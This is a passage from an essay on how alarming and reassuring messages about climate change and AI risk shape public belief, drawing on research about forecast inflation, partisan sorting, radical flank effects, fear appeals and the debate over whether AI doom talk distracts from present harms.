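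Trump made the argument from jeopardy when he said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. He thought the campaign put America's lead at risk. His argument would be stronger if China's government were plainly indifferent to the danger, but *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's attitude.

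Arguments of these kinds are sometimes correct. Beard and Kemp, who want more attention to catastrophe, warn that a response can be worse than the risk it addresses. One of their examples is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a nuclear war stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked could return quickly. Like Sinn, they name a mechanism and the conditions under which it would do harm, so others can check their claim, whereas Kupor did not say which consequences he feared.

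Hirschman had planned to write only about conservatives. By the end of the book he had found that reformers relied on stock arguments of their own, including the claim that any failure to act would lead to disaster.

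## How each side strengthens the other

People who hear exaggerated warnings learn to discount warnings, and a speaker who expects this has a reason to exaggerate. Catastrophism and complacency can therefore grow together even while the evidence about the danger stays the same. Each camp's habit of quoting the other's worst statements may have a similar effect, and so may party loyalty.

### Discounting

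Suppose a scientist believes a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Her listeners have heard many warnings and halve any probability they are given. If she says 10 per cent, they will believe 5, so she says 20. They learn that she inflated her figure and start dividing her estimates by four, so she says 40.

| Listeners divide by | She says | Doubters believe | Newcomers believe |
|---|---|---|---|
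| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 40% |

The doubters end up believing what they did at the start. Newcomers, who haven't learned to discount her claims, come to think the risk is four times as high as she does, and anyone who discovers her private estimate can fairly call her an alarmist.

The spiral has to stop when claims reach 100 per cent. Once listeners divide every estimate by four, a colleague who believes the chance is 25 per cent has to say 100 to convey it, and one who believes it is 60 can't say any more than that, so listeners can't tell them apart. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found much the same in a formal model of a speaker who wants to raise a listener's belief but bears some penalty for misrepresenting what he knows. The speaker almost always inflates, and claims bunch together at the top of the scale. Listeners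 who understand this allow for it, so the inflation misleads only those who don't.

Kartik's model settles at a stable point, however, whereas the scientist's figures keep rising. Listeners who halved her 20 already had the right answer. They would quarter it only if they discounted the same exaggeration twice, first out of habit and again when they found out about it. People may well do that, but it isn't logically necessary.

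Reassurance can spiral in the same way. Suppose a company engineer puts a risk at 2 per cent but knows that the public doubles any risk a company admits to. He will say 1 per cent. When the public finds out that he halved the figure and starts multiplying by four, he will say 0.5 per cent.

The listeners' part in this is fairly well supported. Simmons and Sutter's tornado figures suggest that false alarms make people less responsive to warnings, and *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a 2026 paper on volcanoes, reports that people lose trust fastest when they take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction. The speakers' part is less well supported. In a laboratory experiment, competition led people to make bigger promises, which their listeners neither took literally nor ignored. But the experiment studied promises rather than forecasts, and a proper test would compare what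 people who issue warnings say in private with what they say in public.

Some anecdotal evidence comes from *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post from the months after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed the press in 2023. The writer describes arguing with machine-learning experts who brushed off the danger from AI. Frustration made him more forceful, and he began talking to them as though they were idiots, with "predictably terrible results". He also thought that if someone announces a 99 per cent chance of doom, busy listeners will "assume he's crazy" and stop listening before he reaches the long list of assumptions behind it. They would then discount nearly everything he says, so a higher number would not persuade them.

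A public track record would slow the spiral because exaggeration would damage a forecaster's credibility. If she gives each of a hundred events a 10 per cent chance, about ten should happen. If they do, people can stop halving her estimates. If she had said 20 per cent, they could see how much she exaggerates. Predictions of apocalypse have no such record. Rode and Fischbeck therefore advise climate scientists to make smaller, shorter-term forecasts regularly, so that people can judge the forecaster before judging the big prediction. This helps only as far as skill at small forecasts carries over to large ones, and a researcher who correctly predicts next year's AI systems may still be wrong about extinction.

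Stating a probability helps too, even without a long record. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people decided each night whether to spend part of a virtual budget on salting the roads. They lost money if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. Those who were told the chance of frost made better decisions than those who were told only the expected low. They also trusted the forecast more; a mild night doesn't prove a forecast of a "30 per cent chance of frost" wrong.

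Listeners also have less need to discount a figure from an independent assessor, who gains nothing from their alarm or calm. Finding an assessor both sides accept is harder. Pielke (2022), in *Stuck Between Climate Doom and Denial*, an essay for The New Atlantis, complains that political appointees in the White House oversee the official US climate assessment. He writes that Republican administrations have used it to cast doubt on climate science, and Democratic ones to dramatise the effects of warming. The physicist Steven Koonin had proposed that a "red team" of critics challenge such reports. Pielke feared that this would leave Americans choosing between Democratic and Republican climate science, and he preferred to put experts who disagree on the same panel.

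### Quoting the worst of the other side

Pielke's essay opens with an interview that the energy scholar Vaclav Smil gave to the *New York Times Magazine*. The interviewer wanted him to say either that climate change was a catastrophe or that it wasn't a problem. Smil replied that it was a problem but not the end of the world by next Monday, and asked, "What's the point of you pressing me to belong to one of these groups?"

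Pielke argues that the combatants in the climate debate have "an existential need for their mirror image". A campaigner can quote someone calling global warming a hoax instead of answering a critic who accepts the science but doubts a particular policy. Likewise, a sceptic can quote someone predicting the end of civilisation instead of responding to the IPCC's findings. Even if every quotation is accurate, readers on each side come to think that the other side consists of such people, which makes their own side's extreme members seem more necessary.

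Koonin's career illustrates this. When he wrote about gaps in climate science for the *Wall Street Journal* in 2014, the editors titled the article "Climate Science Is Not Settled". He said at the time that he would have preferred something more nuanced, and remembered his own working title as "Climate Clarity". His later bestseller was called *Unsettled*. A group of climate scientists responded by calling him "a crank" whom only "far-right disinformation peddlers" took seriously. Pielke thinks Koonin was right about some things, including that the 2014 US assessment used hurricane data misleadingly, but that he gave in to the division he might have resisted. Koonin argued that the science was too uncertain to guide policy, then relied on an old summary of economic studies to conclude that warming would barely affect the economy.

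Koonin also recalled colleagues telling him that some things couldn't be said "even if it's true", because they would give ammunition to deniers. If he remembers this correctly, it shows how a debate loses its moderate voices. When scientists hold back an accurate but inconvenient point, the public hears it mainly from their opponents, and it starts to sound like denial.

People who accept the danger but want to respond slowly are accused of what Alex Steffen, an American futurist, named "predatory delay" in 2016. Elkington (2016), in *Alex Steffen On Predatory Delay*, quotes him at length. Steffen compared greenhouse gas emissions to a bomb set to go off in a public square. He asked whether setting the bomb is a crime if it will go off in a year, and whether the answer changes if the delay is ten years or a hundred. His targets were wealthy people who know that their profits depend on the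 damage and say they want prudent, well-paced change, while they "fight like hell" against any change that matters.

Steffen defined the charge narrowly, requiring both a profit and bad faith. It is easy to stretch, since sincere gradualists also talk about prudence and pace. *How ‘discourses of delay’ are used to slow climate action* (Lamb et al., 2020) describes a wider category and lists twelve arguments that grant that climate change is serious but suggest that fixing it is somebody else's job or won't take substantial change. One published reply added more, including the paper's own claim that stabilising the climate requires transforming society, presumably because that would take so long. By that standard, nearly everyone in the debate is delaying something. It is more useful to ask which measures a person supports, by what date, and whether they have opposed those measures when someone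 proposed them.

Ted Nordhaus describes facing the charge himself in the Breakthrough Institute's *Am I the Mass Murderer?* He had argued in *The Economist* against the view that society will almost certainly collapse without immediate and radical action, and a science fiction writer responded by calling him a mass murderer on Twitter. Nordhaus wants emissions to fall and writes that there is "a world of difference" between two and three degrees of warming. It is hard to see how arguing about the probability of collapse amounts to a crime.

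He then does something similar to his opponents. He says "predatory delay" covers basically any disagreement with activists, a much broader definition than Steffen's. He quotes some scholars of genocide and a campaigner who accuses defenders of the present energy system of being willing to commit genocide for money. He writes that these statements are "not outliers" because they make explicit what most mainstream discussion of climate change implies. In his view, apocalyptic language serves "a totalizing political project". One side would therefore call a reader who worries about warming and wants a modest carbon tax murderous for hesitating, while the other would call that reader totalitarian for worrying.

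### What people think other people think

If each side sees mostly the other's extremes, people should misjudge what the public believes, as Americans do on climate change. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 adults in spring 2021 to guess what share of the country supported each of four policies. They compared the guesses with polls from the same year that used the same policy descriptions. Actual support ranged from 66 to 80 per cent, while the average guesses ranged from 37 to 43. Support for a carbon tax that funded cuts to other taxes was 67 per cent, and the average guess was 37.

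Some of the gap may come from ignorance, because a person with no idea tends to say "half", which is an underestimate when the truth is two-thirds. But the guesses clustered around 25 per cent as well as 50, and the averages were well below half. Education made almost no difference. People with doctorates were off by 27 points, and people who had never finished high school by 28. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, but Democrats' guesses were also far too low. On average, both parties estimated national support for these policies to be about the same as actual support among Republicans, or lower.

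The support may be weaker than it appears. Respondents were told that the Green New Deal, a plan to move quickly to clean energy, would bring jobs and a stronger economy, but they were not told of any cost. They might have been thinking of the plan's fate in Congress when they guessed that most people opposed it.

The study is consistent with the idea that loud opponents distort people's picture of the public, but it doesn't show that they cause the distortion. Regular viewers of conservative news made larger errors, but so did readers of small left-wing outlets, and these are all correlations. Sparkman and colleagues also didn't ask people to estimate how many Americans expect the apocalypse, so their results don't show whether the public overestimates catastrophists as well.

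The likely harm resembles what happened to the students in the smoke-filled room. Someone who thinks most people oppose a carbon tax is less likely to bring it up, and her silence reinforces the same impression in others. Sparkman and colleagues suggest the mistake could be self-fulfilling, though their survey didn't test whether correcting it would change what people say or do.

### Party

In 1990 Republicans and Democrats worried about global warming almost equally. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared the two parties using Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. Between 1998 and 2008 the share of Democrats who thought the effects of warming had already begun rose from 46 to 76 per cent, while the share of Republicans fell from 47 to 41. By 2010 the parties were further apart on global warming than on any other national problem Gallup asked about, including health care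 and illegal immigration.

Guber also scored people's concern about six environmental problems on a scale from 0 to 18. In 1990 a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than an otherwise similar conservative Republican. The difference was 2.1 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. Even in 2010, party, ideology and demographics together explained only 16 per cent of the variation between individuals, so party was a poor guide to how concerned any one person was.

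Democrats who said they understood global warming well worried about it more than other Democrats did, while Republicans who said so worried less than other Republicans. Guber's explanation is that people who learn about an issue also learn where their party's leaders stand on it. In the first half of the loop, then, a prominent Democrat such as Al Gore takes up a warning, and attentive Republicans treat his involvement as a reason for doubt. In the second half, once voters have divided, each party can win some of them by stressing the difference, so the politicians who gain from this have little reason to tone it down.

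Guber was cautious about blaming Gore, and her data support that caution. Concern about air and water pollution fell along with concern about warming in the years before 2010, which suggests a broader cause, such as the recession. Separate polls also cannot show who followed whom, since some people may have changed party because of their views on the environment. People who are already committed may also be more willing to say they understand an issue. The partisan sorting is well established, as *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2016) confirms, but it is uncertain how much of it the loudest voices caused.

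The forum post about AI scares used Guber's findings as a warning. Its writer hoped that AI could avoid the same outcome, because in 2023 people's views of the danger did not follow party lines. Polling from that year supports this. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) reports that 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end the human race. By 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives.

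A gap of 3 points in one direction has become a gap of 17 in the other, and almost all the movement was among liberals. The climate figures changed similarly, with Democrats accounting for 30 of the 36 points by which the parties moved apart. Most of the division in both cases came from people becoming more worried, not less. Conservatives' concern about AI has held steady, so YouGov's figures contain no evidence that calling the danger a hoax had reduced their concern by then.

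The comparison does not show why liberals changed. They may have responded to the progress of AI, to warnings from people they trust, or to the technology industry's closeness to a Republican president. People can also be concerned about an outcome without expecting it or supporting any particular law. The climate figures compare parties and these compare ideologies, so the sizes of the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. But a separate survey that September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also found a party gap, with 53 per cent of Democrats calling the risks of AI very serious, against 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. Sorting has begun, but worry about AI is still some way from belonging to one side. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of all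 respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

### When an extreme wing helps

Experiments on the radical flank effect, the influence of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate one, complicate the apparent lesson that moderates should want their extreme allies to be quiet. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two such experiments with 2,772 Americans. In the one on climate change, everyone first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The researchers separately varied whether its goal was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over fifteen years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one. Everyone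 then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

People who had read about the stone-throwers disliked them but supported the moderate group more, at 73 points out of 100 compared with 69. They were also more willing to sign the moderate group's petitions or attend its events. An experiment on animal rights, in which the radicals threw blood over meat lorries, gave a similar result. The gain in both experiments was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The moderates seemed less extreme by contrast, and this held for both Republicans and Democrats. Reading about the radicals did not reduce support for climate policy in general.

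The radical goal made no difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. Catastrophism is a way of talking, so a demand to end fossil fuels within a year resembles it more than throwing a bottle does. On this evidence, a campaigner who says that extinction is certain may neither help nor harm a colleague who puts the chance at 10 per cent. But Simpson and colleagues did not test predictions of doom, which could affect a colleague's credibility in ways that a demand does not. They also did not test the opposite camp, where a politician who calls a danger a hoax might make someone who merely wants to wait look reasonable.

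Simpson and colleagues' participants read about the moderate and radical groups within minutes of each other, which sharpens the contrast. Nobody told them that the two groups were the same, as opponents often do outside the laboratory. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to moderates to shrink or reverse when opponents persuade the public that moderates and radicals belong together. Nordhaus tried to do this when he treated accusations of genocide as the unspoken view of the mainstream. Moderates can try to prevent this by disagreeing with their radicals in public, but they risk the other side quoting them.

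## What alarming and reassuring messages do to the people who hear them

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how people respond to fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. The early experiments compared more and less frightening messages on subjects like tooth decay. Researchers have since run similar experiments on warnings about climate change and, very recently, AI. This research bears on Ereaut and Segnit's claim that alarmist talk about the climate is "paralysing".

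### Controlling the danger or the fear

The best-known theory of why fear appeals fail is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. Earlier theories could explain why frightening messages often worked, but not why some had the opposite effect. Witte built on the psychologist Howard Leventhal's idea that frightened people can try to control either the danger or their own fear.

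In the model, a listener first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them personally. Someone who finds the threat trivial or remote stops there and ignores the message. Someone who is frightened goes on to judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out.

Suppose a resident of the town below the dam learns that the dam may fail, that a spillway would make it much safer, and that her vote next week will help decide whether the town builds one. Because she can help reduce the danger by voting for the spillway, the model predicts that she will. Now suppose she hears only that the dam is certain to fail and that no spillway can save it. With no way to stop the flood, she can still ease her fear by changing the subject whenever the dam comes up, or by deciding that the engineers are after a contract.

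A message that predicts doom and offers no remedy should therefore be least effective with the people it frightens most. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide for health communicators, describes these people as "distancing themselves from the risk emotionally or denying it". If the theory is right, people who are paralysed by the message and people who are repelled by it are both managing their fear.

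Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied the model to environmental risks as well as health. Efficacy is harder to convey for environmental risks. A smoker can stop smoking, but hardly anyone can personally stop the planet from warming or a company from building a dangerous AI system, so the listener also has to believe that enough other people will act.

### What frightening messages do on average

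The most comprehensive test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people. On average, the more frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour towards its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw it was more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

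Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for the backfire that Witte's model implies. Messages with a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. Leaving out the statement roughly halved the effect but did not reverse it. They concluded that there were "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire.

According to an older theory, moderate fear motivates people and extreme fear makes them turn away. Only 21 samples came from experiments with at least three levels of fear, which a fair test requires. The difference in effect between high and moderate fear was −0.05 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). Extra fear therefore made no detectable difference, though the interval includes both modest harm and modest benefit.

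The two efficacy figures come largely from different studies on different subjects, so something else could explain part of the gap. Experiments that directly varied the efficacy statement are more convincing. In a smoking experiment by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, a frightening message with little about efficacy had no effect on intentions (−0.01), while one with a strong efficacy message had a large effect (0.81). In an experiment on bulimia, the corresponding figures were −0.60 and 1.40. The negative figure looks like a backfire, but each comparison involved only 22 people.

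*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which critics led by Gerjo Kok argue that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. In 2013, Kok and two colleagues published a much smaller meta-analysis, restricted to experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. They found that threat helped only when efficacy was high. This is closer to Witte's prediction than the result from the larger sample, but it also gives little reason to expect that fear appeals generally backfire.

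These findings do not settle how doom messages affect people. The meta-analysis compared messages that included efficacy statements with messages that merely lacked them. A reader of a lung cancer leaflet that gives no advice still knows that people can quit smoking, whereas a speaker who says it is too late to save the climate denies that a remedy exists. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, in line with the rest.

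One of its lesser-known results may matter more for warnings of extinction. Messages that stressed how terrible an outcome would be, without stressing that it could happen to the listener, improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that stressed both points changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Extinction is as severe an outcome as a warning can describe, but many listeners may not take the warning to be about themselves.

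### Dire warnings about the climate

The most-cited evidence that climate warnings repel people is *Apocalypse Soon?*, which Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011. They started from the common belief that people generally get what they deserve. A catastrophe that falls on innocent children threatens this belief, and one way to protect it is to decide that the catastrophe isn't real.

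In their first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, Feinberg and Willer measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world. They then gave the students a news article about global warming that ended with either devastating consequences or possible solutions. Among strong believers, the dire ending increased scepticism and the hopeful one reduced it.

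In a second experiment described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences. Half were given sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and half were given sentences with the opposite meaning. Everyone then watched frightening videos about warming. Scepticism was 29 per cent higher among those whose sentences had encouraged a belief in justice.

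These experiments fit Witte's model well, but they are very small. With 45 people split into two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is twice the average effect in the fear-appeal literature. Studies this small fail to detect most average-sized effects and tend to overestimate the ones they do detect.

Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they and two co-authors called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people. Feinberg also belonged to a larger team that published its results in *Nature Climate Change* in February 2026 (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). The team first ran five replication studies of three highly cited climate messages and found limited evidence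 that any of them persuaded people. It then tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted more than one attitude, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and the effects hardly differed between the parties. The just-world finding is a reasonable hypothesis, but it still lacks solid confirmation and only weakly supports the confident advice that people have based on it.

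The claim that fear *motivates* people has not held up much better. A 2018 experiment found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults more worried and more willing to engage in activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample and found neither effect. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tested two messages on 10,527 people. One said that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and the other added that scientists agree it is a crisis. Adding "crisis", a word campaigners and critics have argued about for years, made the message neither more nor less effective.

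### The same message, different effects

A much larger experiment suggests that "Do doom messages work?" is too crude a question. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" text designed to provoke negative emotions. A control group read a literary passage.

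Afterwards, all participants answered questions about their beliefs and about policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media. Finally, they could screen up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, a deliberately tedious task, and the researchers paid for one real tree for each page they finished.

In this study, the doom text increased people's willingness to share a practical tip by 12.1 per cent, more than any of the other ten approaches. The tip was about how much eating less meat and dairy could cut emissions from food.

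But people who had read the doom text planted fewer trees than the control group. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid descriptions of the damage may have made individual effort feel futile, which is the paralysis critics of alarmism describe. They did not measure whether participants felt that way, and people may instead have run out of patience, because the approaches that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest to complete. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future reduced planting too, though it was the most effective way to increase support for climate policy. When the researchers adjusted for the time each approach took, some of the reductions remained.

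The text also reduced support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change. This is the best evidence that doom-laden messages repel some listeners. The finding applies to a minority, since average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100, and the researchers had to estimate what most participants had believed beforehand. Still, it suggests that campaigners should use different messages to get supporters to spread the word and to win over doubters.

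In a linked study, academics predicted the American results for beliefs and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group predicted the effect on tree planting better than a simple rule such as "nothing will work".

### Reassurance and remedies

In 2016, after reports that the growth of global carbon emissions had slowed, the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding tested whether good news motivates people more than bad news. Some participants read an optimistic message about this progress and others read a pessimistic one about rising emissions. The optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed, and it left them less motivated to reduce emissions than the pessimistic one did. It did not make them feel that their own actions mattered more.

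Witte's model can explain this result. Hornsey and Fielding's good news was supposed to raise efficacy, but it lowered the threat instead, and listeners who no longer feel threatened have no reason to go on to judge efficacy. Correcting exaggerated climate forecasts therefore carries a risk even when the correction is accurate, because people who hear that the outlook has improved may become less willing to do the things that improve it further.

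Hopeful messages work better when they describe something people can do. *Problem-oriented or solution-oriented?* found that stories about solutions to climate change raised people's intentions to act more than stories about the problem. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans and measured political, public and financial support for climate campaigns rather than household habits. The most consistently effective approach gave examples of successful campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier and bring them closer to others. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points, a large effect by the standards of this research.

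That approach gave people a reason to think that others will act and that acting together works. Such reasons are scarce when the danger is global. But another of the most effective messages was fairly alarming. It described pollution as a stain on America's sacred landscapes and urged readers to fight it "before it is too late", which implies that there is still time. The message had positive effects even among Republicans.

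Adding hopeful language to a grim report does not reliably change how people respond to it. In 2024 a group of scientists published a climate assessment subtitled "Perilous Times on Planet Earth". *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of "The 2024 State of the Climate Report"* describes experiments that tested rewritten versions, including some with more language about what people could do. Some versions produced modest improvements among Democrats, but overall attitudes and intentions hardly changed. Practical advice can also be ineffective. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another large comparison, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not motivate them to change their behaviour. Such feedback is close in spirit to the "small actions" that Ereaut and Segnit had hoped to make attractive.

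### People who expect the end

An experiment can show how a few minutes of alarming messages affect people, but not how years of expecting catastrophe affect them. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* that comes closer to addressing the long-term question. The study examined how beliefs about the end of the world relate to people's responses to threats that include climate change and AI.

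Its lead researcher, Matthew Billet, told the UCI School of Social Ecology that believing the world will end soon "actually predicted greater support for extreme action" against current threats. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that expecting catastrophe makes people give up. But Billet also said that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation, so he apparently doesn't think the relationship is the same for everyone.

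The finding is a correlation, and favouring drastic measures may lead people to expect disaster, rather than the reverse. It also concerns *extreme* action. Someone convinced that the end is near could support an emergency ban but have no interest in a better building code. That would support the claim that catastrophism narrows the range of policies people will consider, but not the separate claim that it paralyses them.

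### Warnings about AI

There is much less research on how people react to warnings about AI, and some of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), work for the agency Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. They believe that AI could cause human extinction, but they argue that saying so is a poor way to build a movement and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

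In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans saw 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of the six.

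This method is good at ranking messages, but it cannot show whether any of them would work. If the messages about jobs would persuade 12 people in a hundred to sign a petition and those about extinction would persuade 10, extinction would still rank last. Everyone in the test saw at least one message, so the results don't show that talk of extinction puts people off. Wording also affects the results. One message, in which the speaker said an AI therapist had made them "doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme.

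In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about their jobs, the top-ranked theme, but rarely saw the risk of losing them as a political issue. They thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore score well on threat and still leave people without a political remedy, so they might take a class instead of contacting their representative.

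Trippenbach and colleagues explain their ranking partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive and cling to their existing worldview. That part of their explanation is also doubtful. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death, and the data supported none of them. Javier Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues also failed to find the basic effect when they repeated a much-cited experiment in 2019. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people find extinction hard to engage with because it is abstract. This may well be right, and their ranking is compatible with it whether or not people have a special aversion to thinking about death.

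A survey at Harvard in March 2026 suggests the opposite, though its sample was even less representative of the public. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey before and after the event.

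Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by only one, from a range centred on 50 per cent to one centred on 70. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 participants did not change their answer. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

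| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. It is equally possible that the experts already knew Soares's arguments, and only two of the ten changed their answer. The newcomers' responses are what one would expect whether Soares's case is sound or merely well presented.

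About 180 people chose to attend this event, and half completed both surveys. Their starting estimate was 50 per cent, while the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after listening to the speaker, who is also one of its authors. Even so, none of the 15 newcomers lowered their estimate, as some should have if extreme warnings generally made people recoil. The share of the whole group who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments with headlines, which had a control group, also found that warnings of AI catastrophe made people more concerned about it.

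### From answers to action

Experiments on attitudes find fairly consistently that frightening messages do not usually repel people and work better when they include a remedy. The exceptions are mostly people who already doubted the danger. The message that should in theory do the most harm, that disaster is unavoidable, has hardly been tested fairly. The evidence on behaviour is much weaker. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that one fear made no difference. Some of the strategies that Voelkel and colleagues tested changed attitudes, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

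Political action is even further removed from a survey answer. Participants in these experiments typically see one message, once, with no opposing view. The public hears warnings for years, along with people who dismiss them, and the tornado figures suggest that repeated false alarms reduce trust in a way that a single message wouldn't. A ten-minute experiment could therefore miss the main harm of catastrophism.

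An experiment could also miss the main benefit of an alarming message, because experiments report averages and politics often depends on a small number of unusually committed people. Suppose 100,000 people read a warning about AI, which prompts 1,000 of them to write to their representative and makes 5,000 others tired of the subject. Average interest might well fall, but the representative would still receive a thousand letters. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to this point in a footnote, where they write that people who, like themselves, already work on AI safety were all "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", the theme that came last in their own test.

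## Whether talk of catastrophe displaces nearer problems

A representative who gets a thousand letters about extinction may have less time for one about software that wrongly refused somebody a loan. Critics of the warnings about AI call this distraction, and they complain of it more than any other form of crowding out. It can happen even if the warnings don't paralyse or repel anyone.

### The distraction claim

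Complaints of this kind multiplied in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and over 30,000 people signed it. The statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war followed in May. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the best-known objection, appeared in June.

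The journal's editors argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also thought doomsday talk let "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the discussion and left other communities out. Their complaint was as much about who profits and who gets heard as about scarce attention. They called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive". Price and Connelly (2023) replied the following month in *Nature and the Machines*.

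Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, wrote that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She made this argument in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an essay published by AIPressRoom in October 2023, and added that she did not oppose preventing fatal AI systems.

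The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they listed were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They accused company laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that directs regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls that cannot understand or reason, and so regarded a machine turning on humanity as fantasy. Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies were in effect saying "look over here", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

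Evidence that attention has moved away from nearer problems does not show whether it should have. Suppose a regulator moves one of its ten inspectors from hiring software to checking whether AI models could help someone build a biological weapon. Nearer problems have then lost a tenth of their inspectors. Hanna and Bender would presumably call the move a waste, while someone who thinks the danger is real might call it overdue.

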